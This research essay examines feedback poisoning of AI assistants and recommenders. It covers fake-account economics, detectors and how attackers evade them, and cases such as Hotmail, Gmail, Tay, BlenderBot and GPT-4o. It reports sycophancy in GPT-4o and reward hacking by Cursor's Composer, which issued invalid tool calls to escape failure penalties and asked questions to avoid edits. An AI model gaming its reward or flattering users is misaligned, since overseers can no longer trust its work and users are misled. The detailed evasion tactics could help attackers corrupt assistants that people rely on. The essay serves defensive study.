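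This attack affects only the person who clicks and leaves the model's training data alone, so it is not data poisoning, despite the name. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often they changed a recommendation. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The attempts are still useful evidence that ordinary companies already want to bias assistants in their favour and are willing to use deceptive methods when these cost almost nothing.

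For a seller who wants more recommendations this month, planting a comment or a button makes more sense than feedback poisoning. That may keep most commercial attackers away from the feedback buttons for now, but cheaper methods don't guarantee it, because attackers could combine them with feedback poisoning. The sellers in the Amazon study bought more advertising while they were recruiting fake reviewers.

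Unlike the cheaper methods, feedback poisoning changes the model itself, so it can affect everyone, including people who ask for code or advice without a web search. A Reddit comment influences an assistant only when the assistant retrieves it, and a planted memory influences only one user. Feedback poisoning also leaves no public comment for a moderator to delete. An attacker who wants a coding assistant to skip security checks, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, may value those advantages more than a shop would.

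Providers may also block cheaper attacks, such as planting text on sites with user-written content. When Zhang and colleagues stopped Co-STORM from using eight such sites, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score may miss some losses, such as first-hand experience. If providers blocked these sites, some attackers might turn to feedback instead.

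### Attackers who do not seek profit

The profit condition also applies to attackers who want something other than money; $v$ is then what the result is worth to them. A government may value spreading a false claim at far more than a shop would earn from extra sales, and can afford many failed attempts.

The Cambridge index contains indirect evidence that political campaigns buy fake accounts. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where a user's phone number shows which country it comes from. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook, where a campaign can use accounts registered anywhere. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation that influence campaigns were buying local numbers, although prices alone can't identify the buyers.

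An assistant is like Facebook in this respect, because its users never see who voted on an answer. A campaign could therefore buy accounts in the cheapest country, unless the provider gave more weight to votes from the country being targeted. The Cambridge team recommends stricter rules on SIM cards, but these would make an attack more expensive only if the assistant required a phone number.

Political attackers also have cheaper options. Zhang and colleagues name state-backed misinformation campaigns among those who might want to manipulate AI search results. A campaign that can publish pages on hundreds of websites may see no reason to try poisoning user feedback, which might not work, unless it wants the false claim to outlast those pages.

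Some people need hardly any reward to mount an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for more than a decade. Someone that patient might spend years voting for false answers about an obscure subject, even with little chance of success. Such a person could manage 25 accounts, casting ten votes from each.

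A saboteur who wants to make an assistant worse in general has to pay more, because changing a common behaviour probably requires supplying a share of all the feedback. The saboteur would have to pay for closer to the 100,000 accounts and keep them all open until the provider trained on their votes.

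## Whether fake feedback can be told from honest feedback

An attacker who pays for accounts and votes gains nothing if the provider detects the fake feedback and discards it before training. The provider can inspect a single item of feedback, such as one rating, or one vote with its prompt and response. It can also examine everything an account has rated and look for coordination between accounts.

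A single star rating reveals almost nothing, because honest users also give films five stars. Recommender researchers have therefore concentrated on histories and coordination.

### Ratings that deviate from the average

The extreme rating that a fake user gives the target usually differs from what other people think of it. A common measure, called rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), uses this to score each user $u$:

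$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{c_i}$$

Here $I_u$ is the set of items the user has rated, $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating of item $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the item's average rating and $c_i$ is its number of ratings. Dividing by $c_i$ gives the most weight to disagreement about items with few ratings, which are the items that a few fake accounts can promote.

Suppose the film site from the first section has grown. Film A has 400 ratings averaging 4.2, Film B has 100 averaging 3.5, and Film D has ten averaging 2.

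| | Film A | Film B | Film D | RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake user promoting Film D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.102 |
| Honest user who dislikes Film D | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.006 |
| Honest user who loves Film D | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.106 |

The fake user's RDMA is 17 times that of the first honest user, but the honest fan of Film D has an even higher one. The attacker can also lower the fake user's RDMA to 0.019 by having it rate 18 more films like Film B, each within half a star of the film's average. Detectors therefore combine RDMA with related measures, such as the same sum not divided by $|I_u|$, which extra ratings cannot lower.

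### Profiles that resemble one another

A detector needs examples of fake users to learn which scores are suspicious, but most recommender datasets don't label the fake users. Mehta's *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007) criticised existing detectors for low precision and for needing a lot of training data, and proposed methods that need no labelled examples. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes a well-known later version by Mehta and Nejdl, which calculates the covariance between users and then applies principal component analysis, a technique that summarises a large table by the few patterns that account for most of its variation. Profiles produced by the same recipe tend to vary together, so they can stand out as a group.

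Honest people with similar tastes also give correlated ratings. In the four-film example, two average profiles with ratings of 4, 4, 2, 5 and 4, 3, 2, 5 have a correlation of 0.92, and Ben's and Carla's honest ratings have one of 0.997. Four films are too few for a fair test, but the difficulty also exists on larger sites. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024), which uses a simple correlation threshold, warns that a low threshold may flag genuine users.

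Attackers can also create profiles that have little in common with one another. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (2009) designed such profiles and reported that they could evade the principal component method and still work. The 2024 threshold paper argues, however, that an attack takes more effort when the ratings are varied. That argument is weaker now that people no longer have to design the profiles, because language-model agents can invent a different persona for each account.

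*Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) tested three detectors on fake profiles generated by a program that had learned the patterns in real ratings. The detectors had more trouble with these than with hand-designed profiles. The principal component method did poorly in general, and on data from Ciao, a product-review site, it found hardly any fake users, whichever attack produced them. The study also explains that accuracy can mislead, because a detector that labels every user honest is 95% accurate if five of 100 users are fake.

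An attack that uses only one fake account leaves no group of fake accounts to detect. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) tested such an attack and found its fake user harder to detect than the fake users in other attacks.

### Accounts that act in step

Attackers who sell their services reuse accounts for many customers, because accounts are hard to get and keep. Better profiles don't remove this weakness, and *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes how Facebook used it to find fraudulent Likes for Pages, which organisations use to reach their followers. The system looks for groups of at least $n$ accounts that liked the same $m$ Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short period. The period can differ from Page to Page, so waiting between customers doesn't hide the accounts. The system can also detect a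 group when a few of the Likes are missing.

The paper illustrates the rule with 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose a seller has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers. All the accounts can like the first four Pages. From the fifth Page on, only 19 of them can do so in any week, because a twentieth would complete a group of 20 accounts with five Pages in common. The seller can quickly deliver

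$$4\times1{,}000+96\times19=5{,}824$$

A seller could have each account like ten Pages at random. That gives 10,000 Likes instead of 100,000, and probably no five Pages would share more than three accounts. Finding the best strategy is related to an unsolved problem in graph theory, but this example suggests that CopyCatch limits sellers without stopping them.

The evidence from Facebook is better than most in this field because it comes from a live system. Staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013 and concluded that all 22 involved deceit. The sample is small. If one in eight groups had been innocent, a random sample of 22 would still have included no innocent groups about 5% of the time. The sample also can't show how many attacks CopyCatch missed. In tests on artificial data, CopyCatch caught nearly all the accounts in larger attacks but had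 trouble with attacks that barely met its definition.

Only five of the 22 groups consisted of fake accounts. In 13 others, malicious browser extensions had liked Pages from real people's accounts, and the rest involved other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. A check for fake accounts might have cleared most of these users, who were real people with real histories. An attacker could hijack the accounts of an assistant's users in the same way.

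### A detector tested on a stronger attack

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) designed an attack and then tried to detect the fake users it created. They trained a copy of the recommender, used it to predict what each fake user would rate highly, and chose the filler items for that user's profile from those predictions. Each time they used an item as filler, they lowered its chance of being chosen again, so that the profiles would differ.

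The detector first uses a classifier, trained on 300 real users and 300 fake ones, to mark users as suspicious based on RDMA and four similar measures. It then finds the films that at least a handful of suspicious users gave the top score, and clears everyone who gave none of those films the top score.

The table shows the results on MovieLens-100K, which has 943 real users, when the attacker added 5% fake users. Without an attack, the recommender showed the target to 0.25% of users.

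| Attack | Fake users missed | Real users wrongly flagged | Users shown the target after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random profiles | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.20% |
| Bandwagon profiles | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.19% |
| Earlier optimised attack | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.31% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 23.4% | 12.9% | 0.67% |

The detector nearly eliminated the hand-designed profiles. Against the new attack, it missed 11 of 47 fake users and wrongly flagged about 122 real ones, so fewer than a quarter of the accounts it flagged were fake. The second stage hardly helped. The classifier had marked so many real users as suspicious that popular films probably looked like targets too.

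Smaller attacks were harder to detect but also less effective. With 0.5% fake users, the detector missed 38% of the fakes, but the target reached only 0.30% of users.

Error rates on a live platform could be higher or lower than these. The detector was trained on examples of the attack it had to catch, which an operator facing a new attack would not have. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that a detector trained on known attacks can miss any kind that the operator overlooked when labelling. But a platform could also use registration details and links between accounts, which Huang and colleagues did not have.

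They also found a way to evade the search for target films. The fake users rated only the items the copied recommender favoured, instead of automatically rating the target. With no detector in place, they still raised the target's audience from 0.25% to 0.64%.

### What an assistant's provider can see

A single item of feedback is more informative for assistants, because it includes the conversation. A provider could search for requests that already contain the claim the model then repeats, like the attacker's requests in *LLM Hypnosis*. But honest users also paste in news articles to be summarised, or ask for stories about imaginary animals, and then upvote the answers. No published study appears to have measured how well a filter could separate fake feedback from honest feedback of this kind.

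The filter would also miss attackers who do not need to steer the model. Suppose an assistant asked for a software library recommends either of two about equally often. An attacker can ask the ordinary question and upvote the answers that name their preferred library, and each conversation will look exactly like an honest user's. Prompts are therefore most useful for detecting attackers who want something the model would rarely write without steering, such as an invented fact.

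An account's history is less useful for detecting fake feedback on an assistant than on a recommender. Many people rate the same film or the same model on a leaderboard, but usually only one person rates each of an assistant's responses. The average rating is then that person's own, so the deviation that RDMA measures is always zero. A provider could instead compare each rating with a reward model's prediction, but it would then distrust the users who correct the reward model's mistakes.

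How often an account votes is a more useful clue. The Google developers described in the first section rated 0.6% of responses. If every answer were suitable, an attacker could collect 250 votes from 25 accounts in 250 exchanges, but accounts that vote on every answer would look odd. To match the developers' average, each account would need about 1,670 exchanges, or nearly 42,000 across all 25. A program could generate these exchanges, but the provider would then have more behaviour to inspect. A strict limit on how often accounts vote would also exclude the most active honest raters, on whom a system like DSybil depends.

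Coordination is harder to spot because users rarely type the same prompt. The provider could group votes by topic and treat each topic like a Facebook Page. But CopyCatch requires several shared Pages, because many unrelated people may like the same Page in the same week, just as many may ask an assistant about a new product in the week it launches. An attacker with one goal needs only one topic, so a company that opened 25 accounts for a single campaign would be harder to catch than a seller of poisoning services who reused accounts for many customers.

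### When honest raters disagree

Honest people often disagree about which answers are good, which makes fake feedback harder to detect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

With so little agreement, a provider needs many votes to recognise a dishonest rater. Suppose honest users agree with a trusted reference 56% of the time, and an attacker reverses every judgement and so agrees 44% of the time. A test that misclassifies about 5% of each kind of user needs about 180 votes per account. A user who rates 0.6% of responses would have to see 30,000 responses to cast 180 votes. An attacker who lies about only one topic would be even harder to find. Agreement is probably higher on questions with clear answers, so such tests might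 still work in areas like coding.

Wu also tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded choice. In a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the response that the participant had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report the switch in 91% of 200 such trials, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four switches. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the answer they had rejected as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

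The page showed only one response, so participants could not compare the two again. The experiment also involved altered votes, not fake accounts. It suggests that a provider couldn't rely on users to notice votes changed by malware, even if the provider asked them to confirm their choices.

Standard checks of the reward model also missed altered labels. Wu swapped random labels in the training data of two small reward models and measured accuracy as how often each model scored the better response higher in test pairs. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of better and worse responses was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other.

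When half the labels were swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random. But the reward model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the system was steadily improving. Wu also describes a scoring error in UltraFeedback, the dataset that stood in for honest votes in *LLM Hypnosis*. Correcting the error changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by manual inspection, months after release.

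Statistical tests could detect even the 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. Wu writes that standard deployments have neither. A large provider could have both, so this limitation reflects usual practice more than what is possible.

Wu's swaps covered the whole dataset, while a fake user's votes may concern one subject. If an attack reversed every judgement a reward model made about one software library, and that library made up 0.025% of the test pairs, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.025 percentage points. A provider would have to test that subject separately to notice the attack.

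Language models are an imperfect substitute for human checkers. Wu asked 15 models to judge pairs of responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases. When the user reported the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Newer models may do better than these, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, but an attacker could still try to sway a model judge by putting arguments in the conversation it reads.

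### Tracing harmful feedback

A provider can also start from the harm and look for the votes that caused it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used the same mathematics for this that attackers had used to choose which users to influence. They begin with a small validation set of comparisons they trust, and estimate how each training comparison $d$ affects the reward model's loss on that set:

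$$\mathcal I(d)=-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_d$$

Here $\ell_d$ is the training loss on comparison $d$, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the trusted set, and $H$ is again the curvature matrix. A positive score means the comparison makes the model worse at predicting the trusted judgements.

In one test, they changed 6.6% of 15,000 labels to favour longer answers, and in another they changed 4.2% to favour flattery. The method scored a corrupted comparison above a clean one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for flattery, where guessing would give 50%. Other methods that score each comparison reached about 60%. GPT-4o came closer to the method's performance. At the same rate of false alarms, it found 5 percentage points fewer of the labels changed to favour length and 15 points fewer of those changed to favour flattery.

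The method also found errors in the original human labels. When people checked the 100 comparisons with the highest scores for length bias, they judged 47 labels wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore useful for deciding which labels to inspect first, but a provider that automatically deleted the top 100 would have thrown out at least 38 correct labels.

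These were biased labels, not an attack, and success depended on how closely the trusted comparisons resembled the training data. As few as 50 were enough if the resemblance was close, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. Trusted comparisons about the length of answers would probably not expose false votes about a software library.

The method may therefore suit investigations better than routine screening. If users report that an assistant has started to recommend an unsafe library, the provider can write 50 trusted comparisons about that library and look for the votes that pushed the model the other way. This is practical for a reward model of the size they tested, since preparing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours and scoring them another minute and a half. But by then the model has already learned from the votes. Amazon can delete a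 fake review and recalculate the product's rating, whereas an assistant's provider has to retrain the model, correct it or go back to an earlier version.

### Reviewers with the same source of money

The most direct evidence about coordinated feedback on AI systems comes from public blockchains, where anyone can trace who paid whom. ERC-8004, a standard launched in January 2026, lets AI agents register an identity and collect public ratings. Leaving a rating typically costs between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the ratings on three blockchains up to mid-May and looked up which account had first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source.

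| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged reviewers | Rated agents left without valid feedback after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Some of these groups were almost certainly automated. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a perfect score of 100 to ten agents. Only one of those accounts made any transactions afterwards, and 56 of them had made the same number of transactions before.

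The percentages count reviewers who share a source of money, and nobody has confirmed that these reviewers are fake. Friends may fund each other's accounts, and a company may set up accounts for its customers. Among agents that still had some valid feedback afterward, removing the flagged ratings lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by nine on BNB Smart Chain. If the flagged reviewers on BNB Smart Chain were trying to promote agents, their ratings had the opposite effect on the typical score. They may instead have been attacking rivals or running automated tests.

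Evidence that reviewers supplied did not help separate flagged reviewers from the others. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 93% of the ratings that claimed to include proof of payment, and the same share of those with no evidence. The system never checked the proofs, so anyone could make one up.

An AI company can't see its users' finances like this, and free accounts may involve no payment, but it can look for shared payment cards, phone numbers, devices and internet addresses. Such links may be less common than the 59% to 91% on the blockchains, because those reviewers had little reason to hide. The standard's only check on who may rate stops agents' owners and operators from rating their own agents, and they can get around it by opening another account. If an AI company discarded votes from linked accounts, careful attackers would pay for separate phone numbers and internet connections.

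### Honest users who look like attackers

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of accounts that are fake, $t$ the share of fake accounts that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged accounts that are really fake is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are fake, and the detector performs about as well as the one Huang and colleagues tested against their own attack, flagging 77% of fake accounts ($t$) and 13% of honest ones ($f$). It would flag 770 fake accounts and about 130,000 honest ones, so only about 0.6% of the flagged accounts would be fake. For half of them to be fake with the same $t$, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,300 honest accounts.

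Even if a provider only ignored the votes of the 130,000 wrongly flagged people instead of banning them, it would bias the model. A large service could lose 13% of its votes at random with little effect, but these errors wouldn't be random. Methods that detect unusual ratings are most likely to flag people with unusual views, as they flagged the honest fan of Film D. On an assistant, these might include specialists who know that a popular answer is wrong, or speakers of a language in which the model performs badly. Discarding their votes would push the model further towards the majority's opinion and make it harder to correct.

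Organised campaigns are even harder to classify. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a software library discover that an assistant keeps recommending an old version with a security flaw, and ask their users to downvote those answers. Two hundred people do so in the same week, many for the first time. A search for coordination would flag them before it flagged 25 fake accounts promoting a rival library. Facebook counts a Like as ill-gotten if it "doesn't come from someone truly interested in connecting with a Page", but a provider can't tell from the timing of votes whether the voters are interested or sincere.

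In this case, someone could check whether the old version really has the flaw, and the provider could accept or reject the votes accordingly. That would not work for a political campaign or a dispute about taste. The provider could instead limit the combined weight of accounts that act together, so that 200 coordinated votes count as perhaps 20. This would weaken an attack without requiring the provider to decide who is sincere, but it would also give 200 real people who voted together over a shared complaint much less influence than 200 who voted independently.

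## What has happened to deployed systems that learn from feedback

The last premise of the argument from precedent is that attackers target live systems, and the trade in fake reviews and fake orders shows that they do so on shopping sites. Spam filters are a closer parallel to AI assistants, because email providers train them on judgements that users make with a click.

### False "not spam" reports

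Email services let users mark a message as spam or move it out of the junk folder. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) describes how services such as Yahoo! Mail and Gmail use these labels to train their filters. Most users label very little, so a spammer who opens many accounts, sends spam to them and reports it as legitimate can supply a large share of the labels for that spam.

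In June 2010, Microsoft filed a lawsuit accusing a group of using false feedback to get spam past Hotmail's filters. The defendants had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand, according to *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* by Scarrow (2010), who managed Microsoft's safety services. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that, according to the complaint, the group moved up to 200,000 of its own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then allegedly told Microsoft that the messages couldn't be spam, citing statistics that showed people moving them out of junk folders, and Microsoft unblocked them. In this account, the false votes worked at least partly by misleading Microsoft's staff.

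These are Microsoft's allegations, though a company has little reason to invent a story about being fooled by a spammer. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) described the case as a warning to anyone whose filter learns from users. The main defendant had already paid Microsoft $2 million to settle an earlier spam lawsuit, which gives some idea of how much money was at stake.

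Spammers also use accounts that belong to real people. For *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider, where bots used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes let the spammers keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. Existing detection methods could not find these accounts. Their new method, which groups accounts by voting behaviour, identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

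Gmail has faced the same kind of attack. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many accounts took part or how much spam got through. This is strong evidence that attackers repeatedly try to poison a live model through its feedback buttons, but only weak evidence about how often they succeed.

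Spammers also have some advantages that someone attacking an assistant would not. A spammer can write both the message and its label, which only a privileged attacker could do on an assistant. Spammers can also send a test message to their own account and see immediately whether it reaches the inbox. Each message that gets through may earn them money the same day.

### Google's defences, and how they would work for an assistant

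Bursztein recommends three defences against this kind of poisoning. The first is to prevent any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give less weight to each additional report from the same user.

If a user's first vote counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, an account that votes 1,000 times has a total weight of about 7.5, only five times that of an account that votes twice. The 25 accounts in the earlier example, with ten votes each, would have a combined weight of 73 instead of 250. But an attacker could restore the full 250 by opening 250 accounts and voting once from each. At the average American price of 26 cents per account, phone verification would then cost $65 instead of $6.50. If the Hotmail spammers had two million accounts and used them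 equally, each account rescued at most one message every ten days, so a cap on each account would hardly have affected them. Bursztein also acknowledges that such limits have a side effect, because they are a major reason a black market in accounts exists.

The second defence is to compare the newly trained model with the previous one before release. Google can run both filters on the same traffic without letting the new one act, try the new one on a fraction of users, or test it on old data. A sudden change in what the filter lets through is a warning.

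An assistant's provider can make the same comparison, but a narrow attack would be easy to miss. If one question in 5,000 concerns a certain software library, a comparison on 10,000 typical prompts would include about two such questions. The provider would also have to decide which differences matter, because two versions of an assistant rarely give the same answer word for word. Spam filters are easier to compare because two of them either agree about a message or don't.

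The third is what Bursztein calls a golden dataset, a fixed collection of known attacks and normal content that every new model must classify correctly before release. Fake users cannot change it with their votes. For an assistant, the dataset could include requests for code that should check a security certificate, which would catch the insecure code in *LLM Hypnosis*. It could not cover every false claim someone might want to spread.

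Gmail combines a reputation system, two kinds of classifier and other techniques that Google keeps secret, so an attacker who corrupts one of them may still fail. An assistant usually answers with a single model, although a provider can train it on several reward signals.

Bursztein writes that attackers also use false feedback to get a system to penalise innocent people. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google stores. Others use false reports to hurt competitors, or give fake likes to innocent people's posts so that the platform punishes them. Bursztein tells designers to assume that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized to attack legitimate users and content". He advises them to check whether feedback is authentic and to combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

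### Whether Tay learned from its attackers

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging apps on March 23, 2016, is the most famous case of users corrupting an AI system. Tay was soon praising Hitler. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

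People often cite the chatbot Tay as an example of data poisoning. According to CNN (2016), Tay picked up new language as people talked to it. But CNN also reported a simpler weakness: Tay would repeat anything a user said after the words "repeat after me".

The social scientist Russell Thomas reconstructed the attack on Tay from 4chan posts on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users there began trying to provoke Tay at about 11:00 and got some laughs, but Thomas saw no sign that they had poisoned it in those first hours. At about 16:50 someone discovered the "repeat after me" command, and five minutes later another user posted instructions. Thomas thought the command was probably a fixed rule left over from development.

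Thomas first wrote that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come up again in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding no evidence that Tay reused the text. *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) reached a similar conclusion from tens of thousands of tweets. It found that users had almost always dictated the offensive ones. Many of the screenshots that spread online showed only Tay's half of the exchange.

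Some of the bad tweets had no such prompt. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought this looked like a clumsy combination of phrases from a large body of text. Smerity notes in *TayAndYou* that many of Tay's most widely shared replies were almost exact copies of older tweets, including one from a month before, so the offensive material may have been in the training data before launch. Smerity thinks Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all.

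MIT Technology Review (2016) disagrees on that point, stating that Microsoft designed Tay to work users' text into its replies and tweets, though the magazine doubts that recording and reassembling strings of words should be called "learning". None of these outsiders had Tay's code. The evidence suggests that users dictated the worst tweets, but it does not settle whether they also changed what Tay said to others. Either way, the attackers supplied text, not ratings. Tay does show how quickly strangers will organise against a public chatbot without being paid.

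Thomas also quotes a developer whose small chatbot did learn from its users. Within a day or two it was making racist remarks, which the developer traced through the logs to one hateful user. The developer left it running, and after a few months of other conversations the remarks had become rarer but had not stopped. This is an anecdote about a hobby project, but in it, what one user said to the chatbot came out in its conversations with everyone else, which is what people wrongly assume happened with Tay.

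### Hostile users in BlenderBot's training data

Meta had to deal with users like Tay's when it trained a successor to its public chatbot BlenderBot 3. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* analysed 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022 and classed 26% as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages in the conversation. For a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), paid workers checked messages that people had sent to the bot. They judged 31% of the messages poor, and 42% of the poor ones rude or inappropriate.

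Rude users could still vote honestly, and the researchers concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine. In ordinary conversations, paid workers approved of 92% of the bot messages that users had liked and 85% of those without feedback. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 81% and 77%. A like in an adversarial conversation was therefore still a sign of quality, though a weaker one.

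They also tried to remove unreliable voters. They trained a model on part of the feedback, compared its predictions with the remaining votes, and dropped all feedback from any user whose votes differed from the predictions too often. The table shows how accurately reward models trained on different data told good messages from bad ones.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% |
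| Users' votes after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
| Paid workers' judgements | 88.8% |
| Paid workers' judgements and the filtered votes | 89.2% |

The filter helped a little. About 23,000 paid judgements were more useful than 94,000 public votes, although the comparison favours the paid workers because their colleagues also labelled the test examples. The finished chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor, so Meta improved the model with public data even though many users were hostile.

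This is probably the best-documented attempt to train a chatbot on feedback from the public, including trolls. But trolls acting independently are easier to withstand than accounts working toward the same goal. The filter would also probably keep the votes of someone who lied about only one subject.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes contributed to a harmful change in ChatGPT in April 2025, with no attacker involved. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

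OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on May 2. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' votes, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

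OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the votes. The first post also says that OpenAI was already using votes to train its models, so apparently only the additional reward signal was new.

OpenAI's release checks missed the problem, although they included a comparison of the new model with the old one, as Bursztein advises. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and votes were among the measures it compared. If training on votes had made the model too agreeable, it would tend to do well on a test that counted votes. OpenAI's equivalent of the golden dataset, the tests a model had to pass before release, did not include one for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users.

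By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy, and to add an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback.

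Users' votes can therefore help move one of the most widely used models in a direction its developer did not want, and the change can pass the developer's checks. But these votes came from many users who shared a weakness for flattery, and a group of fake users would have to produce a comparable signal on their own. A narrower change might take fewer votes and would be harder to notice. OpenAI needed two days to recognise the flattery problem even though it appeared in conversations on every subject.

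### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do with it. Jackson and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version, as little as five hours after the previous one.

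Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Training on user feedback raised the measure of how often the model's edits stayed in the user's code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut the delay before responses by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but they show that ordinary users' behaviour measurably changes a commercial model within hours or days.

Training on live behaviour also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wants. In one, the model exploited a rule about tool calls, the formatted commands Composer has to issue to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid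 calls as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Neither case involved a dishonest user, but both show that small errors in how a company turns behaviour into rewards can have large effects. An attacker might exploit the same errors. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from live users, since people trying to get work done will complain about a model that only appears to help. That is true of honest users, but a fake user could keep a harmful edit and never complain.

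The size of the operation offers some protection. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, so a few dozen fake accounts would contribute only a tiny part of each batch. Whether that would stop a narrow attack depends on whether the share of poisoned feedback or the number of poisoned examples matters more, which is unsettled. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Training on a smaller group of people would give each of them, including any fake user, more influence.

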